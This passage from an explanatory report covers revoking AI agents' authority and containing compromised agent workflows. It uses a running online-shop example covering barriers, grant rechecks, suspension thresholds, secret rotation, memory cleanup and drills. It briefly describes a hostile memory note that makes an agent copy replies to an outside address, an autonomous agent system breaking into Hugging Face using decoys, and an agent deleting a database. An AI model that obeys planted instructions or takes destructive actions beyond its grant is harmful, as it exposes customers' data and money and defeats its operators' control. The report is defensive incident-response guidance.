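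4. **Account for messages in transit.** The queue may report that it is empty just after sending a refund, and the payment service may report that it has nothing pending just before the refund arrives. Both reports are true, yet a refund is on its way. Each message therefore has its own number, and the system has to match every message sent with a record that the receiving service accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
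5. **Report the result.** The result is "finished" if every barrier is in place and every job and message is accounted for. It is "unfinished" if there is a known job or message that could still act, and "undeterminable" if evidence is missing or contradictory. A long silence never turns either of the last two into "finished".

The order of events at each service determines what happens to a particular refund. For example, the shop might retire the grant at 14:00 and the payment service might install its barrier at 14:02.

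| Refund | Reaches the payment service | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13:58 | The service accepts it and pays |
| B | 14:01 | The service accepts it and pays, because its barrier isn't in place yet |
| C | 14:03 | The service refuses it |

The shop can then receive a report of "finished" even though refunds A and B may be fraudulent and the money may not have left yet. The report means only that no further refund can start under the old grant. It also includes exact receipts for the two refunds, which the staff need to follow up on.

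The procedure also covers shared agents. If the lookup agent is running a search for the refund agent, the search may continue only if another current grant would allow the same search on its own, and the system must record the switch to that grant. Otherwise the shared agent would still be acting under the retired grant. In the shop's case, the search would probably have to stop, because the support manager's grant lets the lookup agent read only the record of a customer who has written in.

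### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and ran it through 17 scenarios, including crashes, missing barriers and messages in transit, and it gave the expected outcome in all of them. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. To test the checker, the researchers also gave it 44 falsified records, and it rejected them all.

In the most informative scenarios, a worker process had scheduled the same kind of action before anyone tried to stop it, so the outcomes can be compared.

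| What the controller did | Runs | Did the late action go through? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and got an acknowledgement | 2 | Yes, both times |
| Also retired the authority, but installed no barrier | 1 | Yes |
| Also installed a barrier at the service | 2 | No, neither time |

The barrier also held in two other scenarios, a system restart and a process trying to act on out-of-date information. So in this prototype the barrier stopped the late action, and retiring the authority centrally was not enough to do so.

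The researchers ran all of this on their own system. The worker was a real process, but the services were local stand-ins and the actions were harmless entries in a record. No MCP server, A2A agent or payment company was involved. The researchers also chose the scenarios, the expected outcomes and the 44 falsified records, so the scores show that the code follows the design, but not whether ordinary services could supply the evidence it needs or how long a shutdown would take.

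A mathematical proof also shows that the system never wrongly reports "finished", but it rests on nine assumptions, including that the list covers every service and channel the retired authority could reach and that no protected action can get around the barriers. Companies that keep finding agents they didn't know about will struggle to meet the first assumption, and a service missing from the list would make the report worthless without anyone noticing.

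### Checking authority again when an action takes effect

A company can adopt the most useful part of this procedure, checking an agent's authority again just before an action takes effect, without the rest. Many systems check authority only when a request arrives. That hardly matters for a call that takes half a second, but a refund that waits in a queue overnight may go out 12 hours after the last check.

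The remedy is to check the grant again when the action takes effect. At the shop, each queued refund would include a reference to the grant that authorized it, and the program that processes the queue would look up that grant just before paying. If the shop had revoked the grant, the program would cancel the refund.

The check and the payment have to happen as a single step. If the program checks at 14:00:00 and pays at 14:00:02, a revocation at 14:00:01 falls between them, and the refund still goes out. To prevent this, the program can lock the grant's record while it checks and pays, so that a revocation takes effect either before both or after both. Zhu and Wang point out that PORTICO depends on the same condition: a call it allowed before a grant closed, but that is still running, must either take effect before the closure or pass another check.

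A reservation lets the shop check twice that the grant is valid, once when the refund agent reserves £50 and again before the shop sends the confirmation that releases the money. Zhu and Wang describe a related design, AID-Guard, that rechecks the original request at this second point. If it is unclear whether the payment went through, AID-Guard keeps the reservation open and allows no replacement until the provider confirms that the payment happened or never will, so that a retry doesn't pay the same refund twice.

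The shop's own program has to check that the finance manager's grant is still valid at the last point the shop controls, just before it sends the refund to the payment service. The payment service can identify the account that sent the refund, but it has no record of the grant. Revoking the grant once the refund has been sent doesn't stop the refund, so the shop has to find out what happened to it and can't assume that the revocation cancelled it.

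Rechecking 20 refunds a day takes very little work, though a company with millions of small actions might recheck only the ones it can't reverse. Rechecking can also delay refunds to honest customers. If the shop retires the grant because of one forged approval, every genuine refund in the queue fails too, and somebody has to approve them again. That seems acceptable, because a late refund is easier to put right than a stolen one.

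### Services that can't show they have stopped

Some services have no reliable way to check what is still pending, no barrier, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Zhu and Wang argue that nobody can establish from outside whether such a service has stopped.

Suppose the shop asks the translation company to cancel all its work. The company's agent acknowledges the request, and the shop hears nothing more. The agent may have deleted the tickets, or it may have a job scheduled for next month that will send them somewhere else. The shop sees the same acknowledgement and silence in both cases, so it can't tell from what it sees which one happened. Waiting a week would rule out a job due tomorrow but not one due next month.

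The only correct result is "undeterminable", and that may never change. Zhu and Wang allow a company to escalate the problem or isolate the service, but not to call the work finished just because enough time has passed. The shop could keep answering tickets while its systems reject anything the translation agent sends. That would protect the shop's systems, but not the copies of tickets the agent already holds.

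This problem will become more common as companies connect their agents to one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that an organisation can reach every agent in a system when it runs them all, but not when several organisations share the system. The shop can't install a barrier on another company's server, so it has to choose suppliers that offer one, or at least a list of pending jobs and a firm expiry time. It has to ask for these before it connects the agent, while it can still choose another supplier.

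An expiry time helps only if the service enforces it on everything that came from the original request. If a translation agent's access ends at midnight but it has already handed a ticket to a subcontractor, the subcontractor may keep working the next day.

Revocation doesn't undo past actions, even when a report that it has "finished" is complete and correct. Refunds A and B have gone out, an email that a customer has read can't be unread, and an attacker who copied customer records still has them. Reversing a payment is a new action that needs its own authority, which the retired grant can't provide.

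## In what order should a team contain a compromised workflow and restore access?

An official at the American cyber agency CISA told MeriTalk that organisations have long struggled with the "correct sequencing of actions" when they evict skilled attackers. In July 2025 the agency released a free tool that builds an eviction plan from a database of countermeasures (CISA, *Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025).

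Official guidance for conventional systems has three main phases: contain the damage, remove the attacker, and restore service. The two main American guides are NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) and CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024). *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking credentials, blocking outbound traffic, freezing queues, and saving copies of the agent's sandbox and memory.

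Together these sources suggest ten steps. At the online shop, a tampered software library has taken over the ticket workflow, and an employee notices a reply containing other customers' addresses.

1. **Suspend the workflow.** Staff send new tickets to people and pause the agent's process. Pausing keeps evidence in the machine's memory that a shutdown would erase.
2. **Block renewal of its tokens.** An attacker who has copied the refresh token could otherwise replace every access token the shop cancels.
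3. **Revoke its live credentials.** Pausing the process doesn't stop an attacker who is using a copied credential from another computer.
4. **Stop queued and delegated work.** Replies waiting to go out and jobs at the translation company no longer depend on the ticket agent's credentials.
5. **Preserve the logs.** Staff copy them, along with the tickets and the agent's notes, to storage that no agent can change. Later steps will alter or delete some of the originals.
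6. **Replace every secret the workflow could read.** These include passwords that customers pasted into tickets. Only the customers can change those, so the shop has to warn them.
7. **Look for credentials or grants the attacker created.** A new key or a newly approved app keeps working after the shop has replaced all the old secrets.
8. **Check memory and stored instructions.** A clean agent with new credentials will still misbehave if it reads a hostile note.
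9. **Repair completed actions.** The shop corrects false replies and tells customers whose addresses leaked.
10. **Restore access after a fresh review.** The repaired workflow may have a different library, different tools and different limits from the one the shop originally approved.

The first four steps should take minutes, while the rest may take days. Preserving evidence shouldn't delay the first four if the logs already go to separate storage as the agent works.

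This order comes from practice and reasoning. Nobody appears to have compared it experimentally with another order, and there is little research on recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature, of which 14 correct a compromised state and only two deal with recovery. It also found 660 pairings of a safeguard with an attack in the literature, and nobody had evaluated 382 of them.

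### Should the team watch the attacker first?

*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020), a joint advisory from five countries, seems to contradict the first three steps. It lists pre-emptive credential resets among the common mistakes in handling an incident, because the attacker probably has several credentials and will switch to another, or may do something worse after realising that the victim knows. The advisory recommends collecting evidence first.

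That advice makes sense for an intruder who has spread quietly through a company's network, the main case the advisory covers. It fits less well when an agent can issue refunds or delete data in seconds. NIST notes that some organisations divert an attacker to an isolated system to watch what they do, but warns that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems.

The shop can mostly avoid the choice by separating revocation from replacement. It cuts off the ticket workflow at once, because the workflow can do harm now, and issues new secrets only when it has a good idea of what the attacker holds. If it suspects a wider intrusion, it can also reduce the privileges of other affected accounts, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests when the attacker must not notice the response.

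### How much should the team shut down?

| What to cut off | When it is enough | What stops at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| One token | A thief copied it, and the agent and its other credentials are sound | Almost nothing, since the agent gets a new token |
| One workflow | A malicious ticket or tampered library affected only that workflow | Automatic ticket replies |
| One agent | A shared agent may have stored hostile text | Ticket replies and refunds, if both use the lookup agent |
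| One supplier | The supplier lost its customers' tokens or released malicious code | Everything that uses the supplier's tools |

The shop will rarely know in the first ten minutes which row applies. It should start with the narrowest option that covers everything the attacker could plausibly control, and choose the wider one if it can't decide between two. Shutting down too much makes some customers wait longer, but the shop can restore the unaffected parts as it learns more. If it shuts down too little, the attacker keeps some access and learns that the shop has noticed.

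Containment decisions get harder when an interruption would do more harm. CISA tells teams to weigh the effect on services and evidence before containing a workflow, and to plan how essential work will continue. A supplier-wide shutdown is much easier to order if staff can still answer tickets by hand.

### Suspending an agent without deleting it

Revoking an agent's access doesn't require deleting the agent. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking each agent through four states, partly so that its audit records survive. They name the states, and a company could define them like this:

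| State | Can the agent get tokens? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | No. The company has recorded its owner, tools and limits | A person approves it, and it becomes active |
| Active | Yes, within its grant | A person or a program suspends it, or its owner retires it |
| Suspended | No, but its settings and memory stay as they were | A person reactivates it after a fresh review, or retires it |
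| Retired | No | It never returns. A replacement has to start as registered |

In this version, a program can suspend an agent, but only a person can reactivate it. Reactivating an agent by mistake gives an attacker access again, which is worse than the delay caused by a mistaken suspension.

The review's triggers for revocation include a finished task, a leaked credential, poisoned memory and an unusual pattern of calls. A finished task is a good reason to retire an agent, but unusual calls justify only suspending it until someone finds the cause.

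South advises deleting a compromised identity, but if the agent's central record disappears, investigators may find log entries for an account that nobody can identify. The shop can instead delete the agent's accounts in the connected applications and keep the central record, marked as retired.

### When should a program suspend an agent automatically?

NIST suggests configuring software to take some containment actions automatically, such as halting an infected program, while letting staff choose others by hand. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Neither document gives a formula for deciding when an alarm is strong enough, but ordinary decision theory does. A program should suspend the agent if

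p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the compromise is real, H is the harm averted by suspending now instead of waiting for a person, and C is the cost of interrupting the agent for a false alarm. The same rule can be written as a threshold:

p > C / (C + H)

For example, suppose an alarm sounds when the shop's refund workflow pays unusually many refunds at night (all figures are invented). In the hour staff would take to respond, an attacker could issue 60 refunds of £50, so H is £3,000. A false alarm costs £120 in staff time and delayed refunds. The threshold is 120 / 3,120, or about 3.8%.

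To estimate p, the shop assumes that an attacker controls the workflow on one night in 1,000. The alarm sounds on 90% of those nights and on 2% of ordinary nights. Then

p = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

The program should suspend the workflow, even though about 22 in every 23 suspensions will be false alarms. About seven false alarms a year would cost about £880 in total, and the suspensions would save an average of about £990 a year.

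This margin is too thin to rely on. If the alarm sounded on 3% of ordinary nights instead of 2%, p would fall to 2.9% and the suspensions would cost more than they saved. The shop also can't be sure that attackers succeed on one night in 1,000. It would do better to make false alarms cheaper by having the program hold suspicious refunds until morning instead of stopping the whole workflow. If a false alarm then cost £20, the threshold would fall to 0.7% and the decision would no longer depend on a precise estimate.

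H includes only harm that a suspension can still prevent, so an alarm that sounds after PocketOS's agent has deleted the database has an H of almost zero. The company needs to require approval before actions that fast and destructive.

### Provoked alarms and dangerous stops

Anyone can send the shop tickets designed to look like an attack. If each one suspends the ticket workflow, a stranger can shut it down repeatedly. Staff may then raise the threshold for automatic suspension or turn it off, which would help someone planning a real attack.

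Little public evidence exists on how often attackers try this with agents, but at least one attacker has used decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face ran its own agents over more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity.

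The best defence is probably to match the suspension to the source of the alarm. If one ticket looks malicious, the program can set it aside for staff and let the agent continue with the others. It should suspend the whole workflow when it finds evidence that a customer can't easily produce, such as the agent's credential appearing on an unknown computer. If alarms keep coming, the shop can send staff any tickets from suspicious new accounts. It shouldn't start ignoring alarms after a certain number, because an attacker could then trigger that many on purpose.

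In some services, stopping the agent is itself dangerous. If an agent controls the refrigeration in a medicine warehouse, suspending it might spoil the stock whether or not the alarm is real. The cost of the interruption then applies in both cases, and the condition becomes stricter:

p × H > C

If the attacker could destroy £50,000 of medicine and stopping the agent would destroy the same amount, no alarm could justify stopping it. The warehouse therefore needs a safe fallback before anything goes wrong, such as a simple thermostat that holds a fixed temperature when the program cuts off the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some of its functions when others fail.

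### Why replacing most of the secrets isn't enough

After the first Trivy attack, the project's replacement of its credentials "was not fully comprehensive", according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Mondoo's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-33634*, describes a slightly different problem, which is that the team didn't revoke all the credentials at the same time and took a few days to replace them. During those days, the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets.

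So a team can replace every secret and still fail. If the shop has a key that opens its password store, and two passwords inside, the failure could go like this:

- On Monday, staff replace both passwords and put the new ones in the store.
- On Tuesday, the attacker uses the old key to read the new passwords.
- On Wednesday, staff replace the key.

All three secrets are now new, and the attacker has two of them.

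To prevent this, the shop should first cancel every credential that can read or create other secrets, then cancel the rest, and issue new ones only after all the old ones have stopped working. The ticket workflow is already suspended, so cancelling everything at once won't interrupt it any further. A team that wants to keep its service running while it replaces credentials will be tempted to spread the work over several days.

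The new secrets also need to go to a clean machine. Aqua Security found that, on developers' computers, the malicious version of Trivy installed a program that kept checking a remote address for more code to run. CISA tells teams to account for every way the attacker could return before removing any of them, and to keep watching for re-entry afterwards.

Staff can easily miss a secret when there are many. If a workflow could read 20 secrets and staff have a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The shop should therefore replace everything the workflow could have read, without waiting for evidence that the attacker took it. Aqua told Trivy's users to replace every secret their affected pipelines could reach. Hugging Face went further, according to SecurityBrief UK. After dealing with the credentials it knew were affected, it began replacing others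 as a precaution.

Replacing too many secrets may also break a forgotten program that still uses an old password. Staff can see that failure and fix it in an afternoon, whereas an attacker who returns may go unnoticed for weeks.

### Finding hostile text in an agent's memory

Switching to another model won't remove a hostile instruction that the agent has saved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that investigators record the state of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, including its startup prompts, skills, tool definitions, stored memories and the documents it searches. The team can then compare each item with the version it approved.

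Deleting the hostile note may not be enough either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between blocking a harmful event, repairing the affected item, and repairing whatever the agent derived from it. For example, the tampered library might have saved a note telling the ticket agent to copy every reply to an outside address. If the agent later worked that rule into a template for refund questions, staff could delete the note and miss the template.

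The simplest remedy is to restore the agent's memory from a copy made before the compromise, which loses anything useful it has learned since. This works only if the shop knows when the compromise began. If staff trace it to Thursday but it started on Monday, Wednesday's copy contains the note too. NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. The shop can also run the restored agent on invented tickets, including a refund question, and look for any attempt to contact the outside address.

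### Bringing the access back

The workflow then goes through a new review with its owner and the manager responsible for customer data. The review needs to cover both the repair and the cause of the incident. If the shop cleans the workflow but keeps installing library updates automatically, the same attack can happen again.

The *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends restoring network and messaging access in stages, and only after the team has replaced credentials, checked the broker's rules and tested the agent on a small scale. At the shop, the agent could first draft replies for staff to send, then answer a few customers itself, and finally handle all 300 tickets a day. Staff monitor the old credentials throughout, since any attempt to use one shows that somebody still has a copy.

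CISA says a team that finds new signs of the attacker should contain them and go back to the investigation. The shop would then suspend the workflow again, even if it had just told customers that everything was back to normal. *SoK* also advises turning each incident into a permanent test, so the shop would add the tampered library's behaviour to the checks it runs before every update.

### What a drill should measure

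Binance had to work out how to cancel the attackers' delegations while the theft was under way. A drill lets a company find such gaps before an attack. NIST gives exercises a high priority and says they can include suppliers. Many are tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. These can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not how long a revoked key keeps working.

For that, the shop needs a live drill. It gives the ticket workflow a set of test credentials, and a small program uses each one every second to make a harmless request. At 10:00 the organiser announces that an attacker has taken over the workflow, and staff respond as they would to a real attack. The results might look like this:

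| Measure | Invented result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the owner | 12 minutes | The register named someone who had changed jobs |
| Time to the last accepted request | 31 minutes | Staff revoked everything at 10:14, but an older Google key worked until 10:31 |
| Legitimate work interrupted | 16 tickets and 1 refund | Staff also disabled the lookup agent, which refunds need |

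The shop needs all three measures because improving one can make another worse. Staff could stop the requests sooner by disabling every agent in the company, but this would interrupt more work, which the third measure tracks. They could also avoid interrupting any work by responding slowly, but the requests would then continue for longer.

The time to the last accepted request should cover every service, since an average would hide the Google key's time. The organiser can also plant an extra credential, like one an attacker might create, and see whether staff find it before declaring the workflow clean.

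Staff who expect a drill will respond faster than they would to a real incident at night, so at least some drills should be unannounced. A company whose agents control something dangerous should practise on a copy of the system, and test the fallback there too. The official guides recommend exercises but don't report how much they shorten a real response. Until someone publishes those figures, a company can at least compare each drill with its last one.
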